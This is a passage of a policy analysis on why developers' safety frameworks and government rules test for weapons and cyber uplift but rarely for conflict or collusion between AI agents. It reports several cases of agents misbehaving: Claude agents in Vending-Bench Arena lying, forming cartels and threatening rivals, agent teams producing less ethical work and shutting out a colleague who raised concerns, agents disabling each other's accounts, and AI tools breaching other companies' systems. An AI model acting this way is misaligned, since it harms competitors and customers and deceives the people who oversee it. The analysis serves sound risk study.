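In another experiment, agents shared a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs. Without a way to coordinate, they flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic thinks copies of one model are especially prone to such failures because they tend to make the same decision at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, its agents all settled on the same strategy and then all defected at once. Anthropic expects agents to behave less uniformly in real use, where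 they will have different histories and not all be Claude.

Agents can behave worse in a group even when they share a goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic staff and outside researchers, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks where ethics and profit conflicted. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents produced more profitable but less ethical work than single agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters gave the teams' business proposals 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72. Agents who raised ethical concerns by email sometimes got no reply, and then their colleagues stopped writing to them. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the business proposals and in a hospital task, but it was as large as before in a news recommendation task. The researchers found no comparable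 overall gap in the GPT models they tested. A developer therefore cannot tell from these results whether a well-behaved model will make a well-behaved team.

### From research papers to system cards

Almost all of this work is still at the lowest level of adoption, published research. Multi-agent tests are also rare on the public leaderboards that compare models. In April 2026 Tewolde and colleagues searched hundreds of benchmarks on three leaderboards and found only two that concerned multi-agent systems. These were Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business, and a group of tests of financial knowledge.

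System cards contain a little more. Anderson had counted two examples by late August 2026, Vending-Bench Arena and the tests for Opus 5. The Opus 5 tests measured only ability. Anthropic listed "multi-agent orchestration" among the capabilities it had tested, alongside coding and mathematics.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, has a section on multi-agent performance. Anthropic asked Fable 5.1 to rebuild 166 programs without seeing their source code. A team of five agents that could message each other and share code reached a given score in half the time a single agent needed. A lead agent that could create its own assistants got the highest final score. Both arrangements used more computing power than a single agent. All the agents in a team were working towards the same result, so the test measures whether teamwork improves performance,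 but not how agents behave when their users want different things. The card's table of contents has no heading for conflict, bargaining or collusion between agents.

It has no heading for Vending-Bench either, though Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from June, included results on that test. Such gaps make it hard for outsiders to follow a behaviour across models.

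Anthropic may have gone further in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the card for those models, discusses an item headed "The Anti-Swarm" among the card's alignment findings rather than its capabilities. The heading suggests that Anthropic now examines how its models respond to groups of agents acting together. If so, the item is closer to a safety test than the timed teamwork in the September card. Swarms became a more pressing subject after OpenAI's agents coordinated during the Hugging Face breach. But a test of whether a model resists joining a swarm would be relevant to collusion, not to disputes between agents with different users.

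Developers can also respond to a bad result when no policy requires it. In Vending-Bench Arena, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. Anthropic attributed this behaviour to training the model to resist manipulation by hostile agents and to training it on business tasks. According to Anderson, the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. No threshold in Anthropic's framework mentions cartels or threats against competitors, so the company was free to decide whether to act, and would be again if the behaviour came back.

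## Misuse threat models and the measurement of uplift

One explanation for why frameworks cover dangerous capabilities but not cooperation is that developers include a risk when they can describe how a model could lead to severe harm. For misuse, most of that path is familiar. Some people want to cause mass deaths, and weapons exist that could do it, but most of the people who would use them lack the skills to make them. A model that supplies those skills makes a successful attack more likely, so developers can assess the risk by testing for this ability. Developers have no ready-made account of how conflict between AI agents would lead to severe harm, so they cannot say how much a bad result on a cooperation test matters.

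OpenAI comes close to stating such a rule in its Preparedness Framework. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm would mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
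- Net new: nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible can prevent it once it is under way.

In 2025, OpenAI moved self-replication and long-range autonomy to its research tier, which kept them out of the main tier. It explained that the threat models for these risks were not yet mature enough for tracking.

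### How a threat model becomes a test

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes the usual procedure. Developers and outside experts choose an attacker, such as a person with a basic technical background. They work through what that person would have to do and look for a bottleneck, a step where such people would normally fail. Then they test whether the model gets people past it.

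An easy way to test whether a model removes the bottleneck is to ask it expert-level questions about the step. A more direct way is to run an uplift trial, in which novices use the model while attempting a safe simulation of the step. Developers often use a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. If novices using the model still do much worse than experts, developers may conclude that the bottleneck remains.

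An example with invented numbers shows why the choice of step matters. Suppose an attack has two steps, and 90 per cent of people with only the internet succeed at the first and 10 per cent at the second. If success at one step doesn't affect success at the other, 9 per cent (0.9 × 0.1) complete both.

| Help available | First step | Second step | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 90% | 10% | 9% |
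| Model that helps only with the first step | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Model that helps only with the second step | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |

A model that guarantees success at the first step barely changes the chance of a completed attack, because most people still fail at the second, but helping with the second step makes a completed attack two and a half times as likely.

To measure how much a model helps with the second step, testers could recruit 200 novices and give half of them access to it. If 25 of the 100 with access succeed and 10 of the 100 without it do, the uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance makes that estimate imprecise, and the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 25 points.

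To calculate risk from uplift, evaluators also need to estimate how many groups will attempt the attack, which the trial cannot measure. If 20 groups try in a decade, the model that helps with the second step raises the expected number of successes from 1.8 to 4.5. If only two try, it raises the number from 0.18 to 0.45. The estimate also has to account for whether the model itself will lead more groups to try.

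Some misuse tests don't need to compare groups of people, because how much a model helps a novice matters less once the model can do the work alone. OpenAI, for example, judged that Astra had reached the Critical cybersecurity threshold partly because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws without a person guiding each step.

### What uplift studies have found

In one of the largest uplift studies, Amazon had 527 non-experts write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, some using an unreleased model and some using an ordinary search engine (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). The researchers decided beforehand who counted as a non-expert, which stages of an attack the plans had to cover and how large an improvement would count. The improvement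 had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scoring scale, both for people who used the model from the start and for people who used it to revise an existing plan.

Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model further, updated its content filter and repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the limits. The study connects a threat model to a measurement and the measurement to a safeguard, as the misuse argument requires. But its experts graded written plans, and a plan they rated highly may still fail in a laboratory.

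Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested practical skill instead. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that stood in for stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The graders did not know who had used a model.

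The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but with so few successes the trial could not rule out a large effect in either direction. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

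Other results from the trial favoured the models. In the trial, 69 per cent of participants with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of those without, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants with models also tended to get further through each procedure before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

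Models appear to help much more with computer-based biology than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a range of computer-based biology problems. A developer that tested only on such problems could conclude that its model had removed a bottleneck when laboratory work was still an obstacle.

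Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) dispute that explanation in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, which re-examines the participants' conversations and notebooks from the laboratory trial. For one task, participants had to choose materials on a computer before starting practical work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 participants in the model group who requested materials as having chosen correctly, but many of them had also requested wrong materials. Only 29 used a workable combination and method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded. Models had often given bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift.

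### Trying the same steps on a conflict

The procedure can also start from a dispute between two companies' security agents. Suppose each agent watches its owner's network and may block suspicious traffic, cut off accounts and disable hostile programs. Company A's agent looks for weaknesses in a system that both companies use. This sets off an alarm at company B, whose agent blocks A's accounts. A's agent treats the block as an intrusion and shuts down one of B's programs. Each response gives the other agent further evidence of an attack. If hospitals or banks also rely on the shared system, the dispute could harm people unconnected to either company.

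| Step | Novice seeking a biological weapon | Two security agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A person with bad intentions and basic training | Two companies with ordinary aims |
| Severe harm | Mass casualties from a known type of weapon | An outage, severe only if it spreads |
| Bottleneck | A skill the person lacks | Restraint by the agents, or a person who intervenes |
| Comparison | People without the model | Human staff, simpler software or another model |
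| Result | Extra successes with the model | Extra escalations for one pair of agents |

The actors and early events are easy to specify, and Anthropic's experiment with three copies of Claude provides evidence for them. The agents mistook conflicting instructions for deliberate obstruction and disabled each other's accounts.

This scenario has no close equivalent to the bottleneck. Blocking accounts is part of a security agent's job, so the agents already have the skills they need. The dispute stays small only if an agent holds back or a person notices in time. A tester would therefore have to measure a propensity, namely how often agents fail to hold back, because the tester could not rule out the scenario by showing that a model lacks some ability.

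Testers can measure how much AI agents add to the risk of escalation, but they have to choose a baseline. Suppose human security staff escalate in 4 of 100 simulated disputes and AI agents in 12 of 100. The agents then add 8 percentage points, by the same subtraction used to measure uplift in a biology trial. But the AI escalation rate depends on both agents in the dispute. If one side switches to another developer's agent, the rate might fall to 3 in 100 or rise to 40, even if the other side's agent stays the same. A developer therefore can't set a limit for its own model from that rate alone.

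The weakest step in the route is from escalation to severe harm. Suppose such agents have 100,000 disputes a year and 12 per cent of them, or 12,000, escalate. Severe harm would occur about once in 80 years if one escalation in a million caused it, but 12 times a year if one in a thousand did. A simulation of two agents cannot show which rate is more accurate, because the rate depends on who relies on the shared system, whether the backups work and how quickly people respond.

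Misuse estimates also depend on the number of attackers, which no trial measures. But researchers can at least consult the history of terrorism. Gupta and colleagues based one of their limits on how often known attempts at such attacks had succeeded. Companies have not used autonomous agents long enough to leave a comparable record of disputes.

Purchasing agents fit the procedure less well than security agents. Two purchasing agents might keep outbidding each other for a scarce component, but the losses would build up gradually, and their owners could cancel orders or change the agents' instructions. This scenario would probably fail OpenAI's requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable.

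A military conflict would easily meet the standard for severity. In the war simulations that Rivera and colleagues ran in 2024, models acting for countries sometimes chose to use nuclear weapons. For this to happen in a real war, a government would have to let a model make such decisions or follow its advice, which is doubtful. Still, someone could write a detailed threat model for that case, so conflict between AI agents has a plausible route to severe harm. That route remains vague for ordinary commercial disputes, which developers can stage most easily.

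### How secure is the route from misuse to harm?

The misuse argument makes biological tests look more settled than they are. It assumes that would-be attackers lack particular skills and that this is what stops them. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) dispute the common view that inexperience in the laboratory is a reliable protection, arguing that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, a trial in which novices fail at a difficult procedure may be testing skills that an attacker doesn't need.

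The choice of attacker can also be questioned. A co-author of the 2025 laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that it covered only one threat model, in which a novice uses AI to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Testing whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success in new research is hard to define. Yet people with training may be the more important group. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases, disclosed by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research. A trial of novices would provide little evidence of how much Claude had helped these scientists, although the cases don't show that scientists are more likely than novices to attempt an attack.

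Anthropic and OpenAI wrote biological risks into their first frameworks in 2023, before these disputes were settled and two years before the laboratory trial took place. According to METR, the trial's main result surprised most of the experts and forecasters consulted and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk. OpenAI defends acting early by arguing that new risks may require significant safeguards even if the harm has never happened. By that standard, an advocate of conflict evaluations needs a plausible account of how a dispute between agents could end in catastrophe, but not proof that it would. The security example gives only part of that account.

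OpenAI's framework doesn't prioritize every capability that a malicious user could exploit. It keeps nuclear and radiological weapons in its research tier, partly because researchers cannot fully study nuclear weapons development without classified information. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, although people could misuse a persuasive model, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems required solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI was not discussing conflict between agents, but both reasons could apply to it.

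Several frameworks also include automated AI research or loss of control, which could cause harm without anyone intending it. The misuse argument as it stands therefore cannot fully explain which categories developers adopted.

A defender could reply that these categories still concern one model's contribution to one harm. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework supports this reply, since it defines severe risk partly by what a model materially contributes to a single incident. Its loss-of-control category covers the inability to direct, change or shut down a model, as well as autonomous conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This category would cover an agent that extorted money from a rival company, but it would not obviously cover two agents that each took permitted defensive measures and together brought down a payment system.

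The reply is a persuasive description of the categories, but misuse can involve more than one model. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that bottleneck tests usually cover models in isolation, and so may miss an attacker who combines one model that is good at generating ideas with another that is better at working out the details. Even then, testing each model separately gives a lower bound on the help available, because the attacker could use the better model alone. Testing a security agent by itself gives no such bound on how badly a dispute with another agent could go. An agent that backs down when it meets a copy of itself may escalate against a competitor's agent, and its developer may never have had the chance to test the two together.

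## What governments asked developers to test

Government requests might explain what the misuse argument leaves unexplained. Since July 2023, governments have repeatedly asked AI companies to test whether their models could help people build weapons or attack computer systems, but they have asked much less about how AI agents treat each other. If developers mostly test what governments ask about, their frameworks would look roughly as they do. This explanation requires the requests to have come before the tests, but in some cases the tests came first.

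| Date | Official text | Risks it named | Frameworks already published |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US voluntary commitments | Weapons, cyberattacks, interaction between systems, self-replication, bias | None |
| October 2023 | US executive order 14110 | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Anthropic |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Chiefly misuse and loss of control, in areas such as cybersecurity and biotechnology | Anthropic |
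| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Severe risks, which each company chooses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation | Most of the twelve that METR counted |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and crimes, evasion of control | Most of the twelve |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | The same as California, after an amendment in 2026 | All twelve |

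OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 for severe dangers almost a year before the White House asked developers for such tests. The White House request came two months before Anthropic published the first framework. The three leading developers had each written a framework before the Seoul commitments, and no law required one until SB 53.

### Requests in 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to voluntary commitments. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company try to make their models misbehave before release, with particular attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyberattacks; self-replication; bias; and the effects of interaction between systems and of tool use, including a model's capacity to control physical equipment.

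That phrase, read generously, covers AI agents dealing with other AI agents. It had the same official standing as the passage on biological weapons, yet no framework in METR's comparison has a category for it, and self-replication did little better. So an official mention was not enough to get a subject adopted, although the phrase about interaction was so vague that a company could hardly have known which test would satisfy it.

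President Biden's executive order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies training the largest models to give the government their safety test results. It described the models of concern by three dangers: making it much easier for non-experts to build weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. OpenAI still kept biological and cyber risks in its main tier when it rewrote its framework that April, so its testing did not depend on the order. It may have depended on OpenAI expecting other rules, since the EU was already drafting its code.

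The British government held its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. There, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration expressing particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Britain had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before the summit, which probably led some of them to publish sooner. OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in its reply.

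Pressure from governments had its clearest effect at the Seoul summit. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They would set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable without safeguards, and would not develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Google DeepMind had published its framework four days earlier. Most of the frameworks that METR later counted came after the Seoul promise, and it seems unlikely that so many companies would have written one so soon without it.

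But the Seoul commitments let companies choose which severe risks to cover. A developer could have included conflict between AI agents in its framework and still met the commitments. None did, and nearly all chose biological or chemical weapons. The commitments spread the format of the existing frameworks, but the choice of risks probably came from those frameworks and from concerns that officials and companies already shared.

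Many of the same researchers also helped shape both the governments' requests and the developers' responses. Paul Christiano, who had contributed much of the thinking behind METR's template, became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Jade Leung left OpenAI for the British institute and became its chief technology officer. Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who both co-wrote the 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues that proposed dangerous-capability tests, later helped lead the drafting of the EU's code.

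### California's definition of a catastrophe

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The law requires "large frontier developers" to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations.

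The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The other is damage to property, or loss of it, worth more than $1 billion. In either case the harm must be "arising from a single incident involving a frontier model" that does at least one of these things:

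- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Some conflicts between agents would meet this definition. If a company's security agent broke into a rival's network on its own initiative and caused a $2 billion outage, that would be an unsupervised cyberattack. But like OpenAI's loss-of-control category, the definition would not obviously cover two agents whose defensive measures together caused the outage. It almost certainly would not cover a price-fixing ring, because fixing prices is not theft and the losses build up over many sales.

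The single-incident condition also excludes harm that is large only in total. Ten thousand disputes between agents, each causing $200,000 of damage, would add up to $2 billion, twice the statutory figure, but none of them would count. A biological attack reaches the casualty figure in one event, so the condition excludes little of that harm.

The statute also exempts lawful activity of the federal government. The exemption matters for the most severe kind of conflict that researchers have simulated, in which models advise or command armed forces. If the US military lawfully used a model and the model helped start a war, that would not be a catastrophic risk under California law.

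A framework must describe the thresholds that the developer uses to judge whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The legislature left developers to set these thresholds. The clause does not mention propensities, though companies may cover more than the law requires. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to check it.

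The legislators found in SB 53 that the major developers "have already voluntarily established" the use and publication of frameworks as best practice, though not all of them reported enough. The law therefore cannot explain why companies first chose to test for weapons and cyberattacks, but it may help explain why they have added little since. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework partly to comply with SB 53 and adopted the statute's $1 billion figure, its single-incident condition and its list of crimes. A company with limited evaluation staff has a legal reason to test for the listed harms first.

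From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require the department to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California's bill became law. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it on 19 December and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the earlier definition of catastrophic risk with one almost identical to California's, including its limit to harm from a single incident. It also repeats the finding that companies had adopted frameworks voluntarily.

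New York is stricter in other respects. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each risk and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish a yearly report from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law, which gives New York an easier way than California to widen the definition later. Ziosi notes that Illinois has adopted a similar approach, so California's choice of harms now extends to other states.

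### Collusion and conflict in the EU Code

The European Union published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may do so in other ways. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting on 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

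That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is the only one of these texts to name both collusion and conflict between AI systems. An appendix lists ten model propensities that could be sources of systemic risk, which is the Code's term for severe harm that can spread widely across the European market. The ninth is "colluding" with other AI models or systems, and the tenth is "mis-coordination or conflict" with them. Collusion, mis-coordination and conflict are also the three failures that Hammond and colleagues distinguished in their report on multi-agent risks earlier that year. Another list in the appendix, covering sources of risk in a model's surroundings, includes interactions with other AI systems.

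The Code requires fairly little of developers on collusion and conflict. Under Measure 2.1, a developer must always identify four specified systemic risks, the weapons, cyber, loss-of-control and manipulation risks in the table above. It must also list other risks the model might pose, analyse their nature and sources, and decide which of them are systemic. In that analysis, the developer must treat collusion and conflict as possible sources of harm, but it has to test for them only if they bear on a risk it has identified.

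A developer assessing whether its agents could disrupt payments between banks would have to take conflict between agents into account as a possible cause. It would then ask whether the risk is specific to the most capable models, whether it would significantly affect the EU market and whether its effects could spread at scale. A cascading failure of payments might meet all three criteria, but a conflict between coding agents over one company's software would not.

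If the developer decided that the payments risk was systemic, it would have to write scenarios, test the model's relevant capabilities and propensities with methods at least as good as the state of the art, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It could go ahead with the model only after judging the risk acceptable. For a systemic risk, the Code requires most of what the frameworks require for biological weapons.

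Measure 4.1 governs how the developer makes that judgement. It normally requires the developer to define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The tiers must be measurable and "defined in terms of model capabilities", and they "may additionally incorporate model propensities", so a tier based only on how often agents escalate a dispute would not qualify. However, if tiers do not suit a risk outside the specified four, the developer may define other criteria for what is acceptable, which could include a limit on the rate of escalation. The preference for capabilities is therefore weaker for conflict than it first appears.

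The Code's examples of safeguards also include tools for safe "ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify a model and special protocols for communication between agents. The drafters evidently expected that some developers would need these tools, but so far there is little public sign that they do. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as its public summary under the Code, covers only the four specified risks. OpenAI may have considered conflict between agents and decided that it was not a systemic risk, or may have given it little thought. The Code requires companies to report to the EU's AI Office how they identified risks, so officials may know which is true even though the public does not.

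OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Three months later the EU made harmful manipulation one of its four specified risks, and by May 2026 OpenAI had a category for it in the Frontier Governance Framework. The EU's decision to list manipulation as a specified risk seems to have brought back a subject that OpenAI had chosen to leave out, an effect that listing a subject among the propensities has not had.

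However, the framework sets out three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, and none for the new category, manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Official demand has led to a category but not yet to a public threshold. A company could likewise meet a demand for conflict evaluations by adding a category without a public threshold.

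### Why security agencies want these tests

Governments worried about weapons and hacking long before language models existed. An agency that already tracks people who want to make a biological weapon can immediately use an uplift result to roughly estimate how many of them have become more dangerous. The agency does not need a new mandate, and it probably already has experts who can interpret the result.

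In return, a government can offer the developer tests that draw on secret information. Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. OpenAI cannot study that threat fully because of secrecy, but a government weapons laboratory can compare a model's answers with real designs. In cybersecurity, intelligence agencies may know of software flaws that the public does not, and of the methods hostile states use. They can test a model against these without revealing them to the company.

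Government facilities matter for the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory already have secure premises, technical staff and contracts with the Department of Defense. Outside such places, developers have to use stand-ins, and the EU Code lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" as an example of a suitable test.

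Developers may not adopt a test even when governments have strong reasons to want it. Official texts have named nuclear or radiological weapons since July 2023, but OpenAI builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats, and the middle tier of its weapons category covers only those two. Because information about nuclear weapons is secret, companies need governments to help test models for nuclear capabilities, and it is hard for a company to set a public threshold of its own.

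No agency has a comparable interest in most forms of conflict between AI agents. Competition authorities would want to know whether agents fix prices, and their evidence from past cartels would help in designing a realistic test. But they mostly investigate how companies behave in markets and do not usually examine products before release. Financial regulators have a similar interest in trading agents that all sell at once. Defence ministries have good reason to test whether a model escalates a crisis, at least if they plan to use it, but they could do so as buyers without asking the developer to change its public framework. No agency is clearly responsible for disputes between two companies' coding agents.

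### American and British testing in 2026

The US government's requests for testing have recently become more specific and more secret. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed executive order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. The agencies also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government asks participating developers for access to such a model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it.

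The scheme is voluntary. The order expressly disclaims any power to license models or approve them in advance (Alston & Bird, *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*). An official said on 3 August that the administration had settled the details (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026). The White House had still not published them in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

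Days before that announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The order dates from June, so the scheme was not designed in response to these disclosures. But even after the breaches, the benchmark the US government was preparing would measure only capability and not propensity, at least as officials have described it.

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the director of the NSA both helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it, with no outside check. Secrecy also hinders other kinds of testing, because researchers who are not allowed to see a benchmark cannot easily propose additions to it, such as a scenario in which several agents defend different networks.

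The civilian body that might have taken a broader view is in a weak position. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, in the Commerce Department, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) in November, its staff have been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

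Britain's AI Security Institute has more experience of testing unreleased models, but it too relies on the companies' consent. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the institute would not get access to new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute kept some access to OpenAI's models, since on 1 December it published results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. This was again a test of cyber capability, and the network had no active defenders, human or AI.

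If a government institute cannot count on receiving a model for tests that developers already accept, it has little leverage to insist on new ones. The American and British bodies can make some evaluations easier and more credible, but neither can order a developer to adopt a category of tests.

### Official interest in agents that interact

Governments have considered multi-agent risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 countries backed, found that interactions between AI agents introduce risks beyond those of a single agent. On 10 August 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources published a much fuller treatment, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The department had paid the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, to write it as a follow-up to an earlier study.

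Reid and colleagues sort systems of agents by how much common authority the agents are under:

| Setting | Who governs the agents | Who can act when they clash |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation controls them all | That organisation |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share a platform and agree on its rules | The organisations together, through the shared rules |
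| Open environments | No central authority | Often nobody alone, so controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action |

A company that processes insurance claims with its own agents can change any of them. Once those agents buy from other companies' agents in a marketplace, the company can't change the agents it doesn't own, and misaligned incentives create new ways to fail. On the open internet, it may not know whose agents it is dealing with.

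This division of the problem helps explain why official interest in it has not led to demands on developers. The weapons tests concern the model and who may use it, both of which the developer controls. Reid and colleagues address their advice to policymakers, researchers, standards bodies and organisations that deploy agents, and many of the controls they discuss belong to whoever runs the platform. Governments that follow this reasoning might regulate marketplaces or set standards for identifying agents before they ask Anthropic or OpenAI for a new threshold.

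Reid and colleagues name multi-agent evaluation as one of the missing pieces that other controls depend on, so advocates of conflict evaluations can cite the Australian work as an official document. However, it makes no policy recommendations and carries a notice that its publication does not commit the Australian government to any course of action.

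## Thresholds that trigger required safeguards

Whatever governments asked for, most developers responded by promising to take certain steps if a test shows a dangerous capability. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are.

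In Karnofsky's main example, the capability that triggers safeguards is the ability to advise an attacker so well that the person would have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky pictured an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, and suggested counting any chance above 10 per cent as substantial. The developer could release such a model only if a determined attacker would reliably fail to get the advice from it. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were very unlikely to reach them. A developer that could not do both should neither release the model nor keep it. Because nobody can safely test whether a model would help someone make and release such a weapon, developers use easier tests and add the safeguards when results suggest that the capability is near.

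If-then commitments suit only some risks. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for threats with a real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards also had to be difficult to build, because if a quick, cheap measure would remove most of the risk, a developer should take it without waiting for a threshold. Fraud is a poor candidate because banks would probably respond to the first incidents before the losses became enormous. Karnofsky's earlier piece also warned that if-then commitments are a poor fit for harms that build up over many small incidents, which people may handle better by noticing and reacting. Price-fixing by agents and conflicts between programming agents are harms of this kind.

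### OpenAI's finding about Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. In one, the model finds previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks on them, without human help. In the other, it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when told only the general goal. If a model reaches the threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

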